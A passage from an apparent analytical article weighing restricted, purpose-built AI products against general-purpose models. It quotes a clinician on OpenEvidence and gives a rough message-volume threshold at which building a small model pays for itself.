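Restricted products have the widest appeal because they can improve on a bare chatbot without a special model. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician at Georgetown University Hospital, told Spichak that he gets better answers from OpenEvidence partly because its layout suits clinicians and it gives references. Such a product can also limit what the model may do, and its maker can replace the model when a better one comes out. If restricted products count as purpose-built, purpose-built tools could plausibly handle most of the requests that businesses make repeatedly. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that narrow models can replace general-purpose ones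 for most kinds of task or for most people.

General-purpose models are better for tasks that are rare, varied or hard to specify in advance. They are also a sensible way to start a new task, because the company can see the demand before it builds anything. With the costs assumed above, it should wait to build a small model until a task reaches about 470,000 messages a month, enough for the model to pay for itself within two years.
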